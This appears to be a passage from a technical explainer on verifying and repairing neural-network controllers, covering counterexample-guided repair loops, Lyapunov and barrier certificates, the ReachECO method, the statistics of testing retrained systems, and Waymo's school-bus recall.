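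## Repeating the loop until a verifier finds no failure

When a falsifier reaches its search limit without finding a failure, as in the search that ended Clavière and colleagues' training loop, failures may still exist. If engineers instead keep retraining until a verifier finds no failure, they have a proof that the specification holds for every state in a region of the modeled system. The proof also rules out any new failures of that specification that retraining could have introduced in that region. However, the loop may never produce such a proof.

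### Repair as an optimization problem

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when such a loop must end. They write the repair as

minimize J(θ), subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every input x in X

where θ stands for the network's weights. J measures what the repair should preserve, for example through the original training loss or the distance from the original weights. Like a robustness value, f is negative when the network's output for x violates the specification. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. Robust optimization is the study of such problems.

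The loop instead solves a series of easier problems. Each round minimizes J subject only to the constraints for the counterexamples found so far. The verifier then finds the input with the lowest f and adds it to the counterexamples if f is negative. If the loop ends and each round found the true minimum, the result is also the best possible repair, because the remaining constraints could not have lowered J.

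Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends if f is linear in the input, as in linear regression, and X is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. A linear function on such a shape has its minimum at a corner. There are finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one already on the list. The current model satisfies the constraint there, and no other input is worse, so the repair is complete. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the loop can add at most 32 counterexamples.

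Much the same argument works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, because its output never rises and then falls as one input increases. The argument fails for a whole network because the worst input may lie anywhere inside the box and may move after every repair.

### Loops that never end

Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which may not be the worst one. Boetius and colleagues showed that a loop with such a verifier can run forever, even for a model with one weight. The model's output is θ − x, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output must never be negative. The repair should keep θ as close to zero as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. Suppose that in round N the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2):

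| Round | θ before | Counterexample x | Output | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 | −0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.250 | −0.083 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.300 | −0.050 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.333 | −0.033 | 0.333 |

Every counterexample is genuine, and every repair is the smallest that removes it, yet θ approaches 0.5 and never reaches 1. A verifier that returned the worst counterexample would give x = 1 in the first round, and the loop would end with θ = 1.

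Even the worst counterexample is not enough if the inputs have no limits. In another example, the requirement is

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

and the repair minimizes max(0, −θ). The best solution is θ = −1. If the loop starts at θ = 0, the verifier can return x = 0, and θ = 1 removes this counterexample at no cost. The verifier can then return x = 1, which leads to θ = 2, and so on. Each repair takes θ farther from the solution.

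Most practical specifications fall between these results because they concern whole networks with bounded inputs. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends for such specifications, even with a verifier that always returns the worst counterexample. The question still appears to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* also notes the lack of a general guarantee.

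In practice, stopping at the first counterexample caused no apparent problems. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for several tasks, including digit recognition, and repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks so that they would never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when an intruder was distant and slow. For the ACAS Xu and digit networks, finding the worst counterexample usually took fewer rounds but more time overall. Repairing the digit networks was often much faster when a falsifier supplied counterexamples until it found no more and the verifier then took over. But these specifications concern single outputs, so the proofs don't show that an aircraft following the repaired networks would avoid a collision.

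### Proofs that the loop will end

One way to guarantee an end is to adjust only part of a network. Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, do this for barrier functions, which prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. A barrier function B gives each state a number and satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
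- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(next state) ≤ γ × B(x) for every state, with a constant γ ≥ 0

A run that starts at or below zero can then never rise above it, so it never becomes unsafe. The verifier only has to check one step from each state instead of whole runs.

Chen and colleagues first train a network to represent the barrier function B, then freeze everything except its last layer. This layer computes a weighted sum, so each condition on B is linear in the layer's weights, and each counterexample rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The method picks its next candidate near the center of the weights not yet ruled out, so that the next counterexample removes a large part of them. If a valid last layer exists, the method finds one in finitely many rounds. However, the controller stays fixed throughout. If it is unsafe, no valid barrier function exists, and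 adjusting the last layer can't help.

Some guarantees also cover the controller when the model is simpler. For linear systems with uncertain parameters, the loop in *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (2023) always ends. It either produces a linear controller with a stability certificate or determines that no such pair of the chosen form exists.

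Training a whole network by gradient descent can also stall. Once the loss is zero on every stored counterexample, further training changes nothing, even if the verifier still rejects the network. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which trains certificates that a system's possible paths converge, addresses this by tying the margin in the loss to the verifier's requirement. It still states limits on when the loop will converge.

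### Training a controller with a stability certificate

A Lyapunov function V proves that a controller brings a system to a target state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system moves. In a system whose single state variable x changes at the rate x + u, where u is the control action, the controller u = −2x makes x change at the rate −x. If V = x², V changes at the rate 2x × (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the target, x = 0, so the system is stable. With u = −0.5x, V changes at the rate x², so every state other than the target is a counterexample.

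*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trains a controller together with a neural network for the Lyapunov function V, reducing the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions over a set of sampled states. The solver dReal then searches the whole region for states that violate the conditions and adds any it finds to the set. dReal can report false counterexamples because of its numerical tolerance, but it never misses a real one.

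| Task | State variables | Verified distance from target | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2 | 6 | 430 |
| Steering a vehicle around a circle | 2 | 0.8 | 610 |
| Balancing a two-link robot | 4 | 0.5 | 4,000 |

The distances combine different quantities, such as angles and speeds, so they can't be compared between tasks. Chang and colleagues also trained a controller for a hovering fan-powered aircraft with six state variables. The region of attraction, from which the system provably reaches the target, was 300–600% larger than with a standard linear design method. The region of attraction is usually smaller than the verified region, because a system can start in the verified region and leave it before V reaches zero.

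These proofs do not cover a small ball around the target, where numerical errors are hard to control. For the two-link robot and the hovering aircraft, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The controllers were almost always linear, so the experiments provide little evidence about retraining neural controllers.

Later methods verify neural controllers over larger regions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports regions of attraction with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, and verification up to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. A large volume ratio can correspond to a much smaller difference in width. In six dimensions, a region 7.3 times as wide in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume.

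The choice of counterexamples also affects training speed. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains on whole regions where the certificate fails. For a pendulum, it reached a verified certificate in an average of 1,563 iterations, compared with 1,934 for randomly sampled points. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) checks whole sets of states during training, so it needs no separate verification step.

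Some methods that use counterexamples stop before they have a proof. The first training stage in *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends when fewer than 1% of the searched states violate the conditions and the list of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. The remaining violations could still include real failures.

### How ReachECO repairs a controller

With a Lyapunov or barrier function, engineers can verify safety by checking single steps, but they have to find the function first. Kresse and colleagues developed a repair method, ReachECO, that needs no such function. It follows every possible run forward and works backward from any failure to find an action that would have prevented it.

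In their cruise-control task, a car approaches a vehicle that drives at a constant speed. The controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 100 m/s². Suppose that the car is 20 m away and closing at 60 m/s, and that the controller waits for one step before braking fully:

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Distance needed to stop closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 60 m/s | 18 m |
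| 0.1 s | 14 m | 60 m/s | 18 m |
| 0.2 s | 8.5 m | 50 m/s | 12.5 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m | 40 m/s | 8 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.5 m | 30 m/s | 4.5 m |

The car crashes during the next step, and no action at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 s can prevent it. Full braking at 0 s would have left a gap of 14.5 m and a closing speed of 50 m/s, and braking from that speed takes only 12.5 m. The repair therefore has to change the first action.

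ReachECO works with boxes of states instead of single runs. The controllers it repairs divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and use one action for each cell. The method has five steps:

1. Starting from the initial states, calculate boxes that contain every state the vehicle could reach after each control step. The boxes may be too large, but they never leave out a reachable state.
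2. If a box could lead to a collision, including between two control steps, look for a different action that avoids it.
3. If no action works, go back one step and look for actions that keep the vehicle safe for one step longer. Repeat this as far back as necessary.
4. Combine the repairs. Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller.
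5. Resume the calculation from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The calculation succeeds if it reaches a set time limit without finding a possible failure. If the boxes for one step all lie inside those for the previous step, the vehicle can never reach new states, so the controller is safe indefinitely. ReachECO also records states from which it has shown a collision is unavoidable, so it can detect a failure earlier.

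The repaired controller consists of the original one and a small patch that corrects the action in selected cells and leaves all other cells unchanged. The vehicle can still reach different states after a corrected action, so the method has to repeat the calculation.

Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller the method certifies is safe in the model, either up to the stated time limit or indefinitely. They also proved that the procedure ends if the solver always finds a combined repair when one exists. The argument is that each failure adds a requirement the current controller does not meet, and there are only finitely many ways to assign actions to cells. Boetius and colleagues could not use this argument for ordinary networks, whose weights can take infinitely many values.

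The procedure may still end without a repair. If it tries every action, it will find a safe controller whenever there is one it can verify as safe using its approximate boxes. Trying every action usually takes too long, so the experiments used a short list of actions, sometimes only full braking.

### Comparison with retraining

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers, which crashed in 12.2–33.4% of 1,000 test runs. Their starting region covered gaps of up to 100 m and included about 96% of the states in that range from which braking could still prevent a crash. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe indefinitely. The average original reward, which favored gentle actions and penalized collisions, rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repaired controllers did not avoid crashes simply by braking hard all the time.

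Supervised retraining was one of two forms of retraining in the comparison. A verifier found the last states before a crash became unavoidable, and the researchers labeled them with full braking. Replayed safe examples made up half of each training batch. This method requires knowing in advance which states make a crash unavoidable. Those states are easy to calculate for cruise control but not for most tasks.

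The other form, reinforcement learning, used five runs of 200,000 steps and a reward based on the smallest gap so far. The table shows each method's averages. A state counts as changed if the action differs by more than 0.000001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Controller | Unavoidable crashes known in advance | Proved safe | Time | States changed | Average change in action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
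| ReachECO | Lookup tables | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Supervised retraining | Lookup tables | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Supervised retraining | Ordinary network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO | Lookup tables | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ordinary network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The threshold for a change is so low that the percentages include differences no passenger would notice, so the average change is more informative. For lookup-table controllers, supervised retraining changed the action nine times as much as ReachECO did. The ordinary networks changed much less, but the comparison between controller types is only rough. The ordinary networks had a different structure and may have needed fewer repairs, since the reference network crashed in 12.7% of runs.

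After reinforcement learning, every version tested still crashed from some starting states near the limit where braking could prevent a crash, so Kresse and colleagues did not try to verify any of them. This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because they tried only one reward and one training length. The reward also left out the original preference for gentle actions, which may explain why some controllers became worse at their original task.

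ReachECO also repaired controllers for two tasks with four state variables each. In the first, a spacecraft had to dock without exceeding a speed limit that depended on its distance from the target. The method certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes. Another had followed the speed limit in 75.9% of test runs from the starting region, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

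The second task was to steer a car around two obstacles. The original controller passed all 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The test runs almost never entered some of these cells. Those cells may contain rare failures that the tests missed, or the verifier's boxes may have been too large, in which case the repair changed actions that were already safe.

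### Low dimensions and known dynamics

The systems with detailed results here have two to six state variables. With more variables, the boxes are harder to calculate accurately and the search for earlier actions takes much longer. In a smaller version of the cruise-control task, with gaps of up to 30 m, ReachECO took 3 seconds when it had information about which crashes were unavoidable. Without that information, and without recording states that made a crash unavoidable as it found them, it took 163 seconds. Kresse and colleagues describe scaling to more variables as the most important remaining challenge.

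A proof also depends on the equations for the system's motion. The cruise-control proof assumes that the vehicle in front never brakes and that the controlled car can decelerate at about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far more than a road car can. With realistic limits, the controller would have to brake much earlier, so engineers would need to repeat the repair and the proof.

If a system's equations of motion are unknown, engineers can learn a model of the system from data, as in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022). A proof based on the model applies to the real system only if it accounts for the model's errors. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a small network to approximate the motion of a quadrotor in two dimensions. A verifier that solves this benchmark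 proves that the controller stabilizes the approximation, which may differ from the real quadrotor.

Verification is even harder when a system relies on a camera. Each controller in these experiments receives the state directly, as a few numbers. To verify a system like TaxiNet in the same way, engineers would also need a mathematical model of every picture the camera could take from each position, in all light and weather conditions.

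## Measuring the improvement in simulation and on real vehicles

A proof is out of reach for most camera-based systems, so engineers have to estimate from test runs how much retraining has helped. Many of the failures they have recorded come from searches designed to find them. The 97% failure rate in Lipkis and Agogino's drone tests, for example, measures how often their search policy caused failures, not how often the drones would fail in ordinary flight. Comparing failure counts from searches before and after retraining is also risky, because if the count halves, failures may have become half as common, or they may have moved to conditions that the search rarely tries.

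### Turning searched failures into a failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for the search by weighting each failure. Uesato and colleagues use this estimator:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × c(x), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The sum covers all n runs. The outcome c(x) is 1 if the run in scenario x fails and 0 if it passes. The weight is the ratio of real-use probability to search probability, as in the importance-weighted training loss.

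Suppose engineers make 1,000 runs with the centerline vehicle, mostly in conditions where it used to fail:

| Conditions | Share of real use | Share of search | Weight | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 10% | 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Low sun | 9% | 30% | 0.3 | 300 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Low sun and rain | 1% | 60% | 0.0167 | 600 | 120 | 2.0 |

The vehicle failed in 126 of the 1,000 runs, or 12.6%. The weighted failures add up to 3.8, so the estimated failure rate is 0.38%.

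As with the training loss, the estimate is right on average if the search can reach every scenario that matters, but its precision depends on the search distribution. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* notes that the variance is lowest when the search draws from the distribution of failures. Engineers don't know that distribution in advance, so they approximate it, for example with a failure predictor. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the predicted risk never falls to zero.

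In the example, a single failure in clear conditions would count as 9 failures and raise the estimate from 0.38% to 1.28%. This is a particular problem after retraining because newly broken cases may well appear in ordinary conditions, which supplied only a tenth of the runs.

### Zero failures and small differences

A system can pass every test run and still have a substantial failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

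p = 3 / n

After n runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 4,000 runs, the limit is 0.075%. The 100 clear-weather runs in the example show only that the failure rate in clear weather is below about 3%. Since clear weather makes up 90% of real use, undetected failures there could add as much as about 2.7 percentage points to the estimate of 0.38%.

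Uesato and colleagues describe a car company that judges that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They calculate that the company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident the car is worth deploying. For 95% confidence, the 3/n rule requires about 300 million miles without such an accident. The rule applies only to runs drawn at random from the stated distribution, and engineers must restart the count whenever they change the network.

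Small differences between two versions also take many runs to detect. TaxiNet's Halton model left the runway in 0.6% of runs and its specialized model in 0.5%, while their success rates were 83% and 86%. For n runs of each model, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 4,000 runs each, the results are:

| Measure | Difference | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
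|---|---|---|---|
| Runway departures | 0.1 points | 0.17 points | −0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Success rate | 3 points | 0.81 points | 1.4 to 4.6 points |

The interval for the difference in departure rates includes zero, so the specialized model may be no better than the Halton model at staying on the runway. The specialized model's higher success rate is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test runs. If the true departure rates were 0.6% and 0.5%, engineers would need about 86,000 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

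These calculations compare two particular networks, but training the same kind of network again can give a different result. Uesato and colleagues tested five separately trained driving controllers. The worst crashed about once in 200 runs and the best about once in 2,700. For the five humanoids, the rates ranged from one fall in 60,000 runs to one in 180,000.

Suppose that TaxiNet's success rate varied with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points when it was trained repeatedly on the same images. The difference between one network of each kind would then have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 3-point gap could easily arise by chance, no matter how many runs engineers simulated. Training five networks of each kind and comparing the averages would reduce this standard deviation to 1.3 points.

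### Tests for a retrained system

Engineers need four kinds of test after retraining, because each supports a different conclusion:

| Test | Conclusion it supports | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random scenarios | The failure rate has fallen | The system passes the old failure cases but fails in others |
| Same scenarios before and after | Retraining broke few working cases | Repairs hide the regressions in the overall rate |
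| New search against the new model | New failures are hard to find | Old attacks miss only because the system now moves slightly differently |
| Untouched test set | The final figure is free of selection bias | The chosen version was partly lucky |

Many developers keep a fixed set of difficult scenarios that a vehicle must pass after every update. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* points out that this misses any failure not already in the set. For example, Uesato and colleagues' humanoid passed all of their old failure cases but still fell in other cases.

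Running both versions on the same scenarios helps distinguish a real change from chance. After training on QDFuzz's failures, for example, Kang and colleagues' walking robot succeeded in 12 cases it had previously failed and failed in 15 where it had previously succeeded. If each changed case were equally likely to be a repair or a regression, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time. The test therefore provides no evidence that retraining changed the overall failure rate, although the robot's behavior changed in 27 cases.

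Researchers have to run a new search against the retrained model, because attacks designed for the old one can stop working for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, fine-tuning Hanselmann and colleagues' planner on ordinary data alone prevented more than 40% of the old crashes without making it safer on other routes. Researchers should also test the old model in any scenario where the new search finds a failure.

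The untouched test set is necessary because engineers use the other results to make decisions. Suppose they train ten versions that all have a true failure rate of 5%, test each on 1,000 fresh scenarios, and keep the one that fails least often. On average, that version will fail in about 3.9% of its test runs, which looks like an improvement of more than a fifth but is entirely luck. A final test on scenarios that played no part in the search, training or selection would show a failure rate of about 5%.

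### From simulated failures to hardware

All of these tests can run in a simulator, but a failure there may not occur on a real vehicle, or even in another simulator. For example, if a simulator updates traffic every 0.5 seconds, a car traveling at 11 m/s moves 5.5 m between updates, and a collision in that simulator may not occur in a more detailed one with shorter time steps.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) addresses such differences by finding failures in a fast, low-fidelity simulator and then adapting them to a high-fidelity one. It uses the backward algorithm, which treats the failed run as a demonstration. The search starts near the end of the run, where causing a crash is easy, and learns to cause one in the high-fidelity simulator. It then moves the starting point back until it can produce the failure from the beginning. In several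 driving case studies, this took significantly fewer steps in the high-fidelity simulator than searching only in that simulator. However, the method would have no demonstration of a failure caused by something the low-fidelity simulator leaves out, such as glare.

Track tests can compare simulation with reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to select scenarios and then ran them with a real self-driving car at an industrial test facility. Their results supported using simulation to choose track tests. The comparison needs scenarios that the car passed in simulation as well as ones it failed. A scenario that the car passes in simulation but fails on the track is the more dangerous mismatch, because the search would never have reported it.

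Physical tests are usually too few to measure a low failure rate. Even if Dawson and colleagues' small car had passed all 20 of its physical runs after the repair, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would have been 14%.

Robot researchers can also use predicted failures to decide which real data to collect. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) introduces Roboart, a method for testing robot policies that turn camera images into movements. It changes the surroundings in the robot's images with a generative image editor, then uses an anomaly detector to predict how much each change would reduce performance. Roboart ranks the conditions by predicted performance without running the robot in them. Engineers then collect data in the lowest-ranked conditions and fine-tune the policy on it.

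This improved performance by a factor of two to five, even in conditions where the researchers had collected no data. By contrast, TaxiNet's extra training on intersection images reduced its overall success rate. The multiples alone do not show how reliable the robots became, though, since an increase from 10% to 30% and one from 30% to 90% are both threefold.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Fixes in deployed fleets are the hardest to measure because companies rarely publish how often their vehicles encounter a given situation. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia.

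Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released on August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After the update, the software began to treat some cars that had stopped for school buses as obstructions, and those cars drove on. By Waymo's account, this was a regression, in which improving one part of a system exposed a problem in another.

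The fleet's earlier record could not have revealed the school bus problem. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that they drove most of those miles with other versions of the software. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

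Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. On November 20, the Austin school district complained of five violations since November 5, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, but about five more violations occurred after Waymo had updated the whole fleet. The district's total was 19 in a letter cited by *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, which Topka (2025) wrote on behalf of NHTSA, and it had risen to 24 by mid-January. Two or three of these later violations followed a four-hour session in early December in which Waymo tested two cars around seven of the district's buses.

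One of the later incidents had a different cause from the one given in the recall report. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No," and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting the original fault would not have prevented the assistant's error. Koopman adds that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or slow down, which does not match Waymo's description of cars that stopped and then moved off. The fix may have removed one failure mode and left others.

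The recall report does not mention retraining. It describes the remedy as a software update that stops the car from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, along with other unspecified improvements. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later told a Senate committee that the company was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns and "incorporating those learnings into our systems." That could include retraining, but Peña did not say so. Koopman writes that Waymo was creating additional training data for the problem but does not explain how the company used it.

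The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, saying its recent fixes had improved safety enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It was more cautious with two other faults in 2026 and limited when or where its cars could drive, which reduces the risk while engineers find out whether a repair works. After problems in construction zones, it restricted freeway driving and began to lift the restriction only after it had started updating the software, according to NHTSA. After its cars drove into standing water, it tightened weather limits and updated maps while it worked on a permanent fix, another NHTSA document shows.

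In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the school-bus fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo completed the fix. The query is still open and is not a finding that the fix failed.

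Finding that most incidents happened after the fix is strong evidence that the problem continued, but it does not show that the fix had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, so the period after the fix is probably much longer. If there were four violations a week for nine weeks before the fix and two a week for 30 school weeks afterward, the fix would have halved the rate, but 60 of the 96 violations would still have happened after it.

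A violation rate is more useful if it is measured per encounter with a stopped school bus. Koopman instead divides Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by its local fleet of about 200 cars and gets 12%, compared with roughly 1% for cars with human drivers. But a taxi that drives all day meets more school buses than a typical private car. Peña told the Senate committee that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 10,000.

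Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but citations undercount violations. The earliest incident that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation, and many school buses outside Austin have no cameras to record passing cars.
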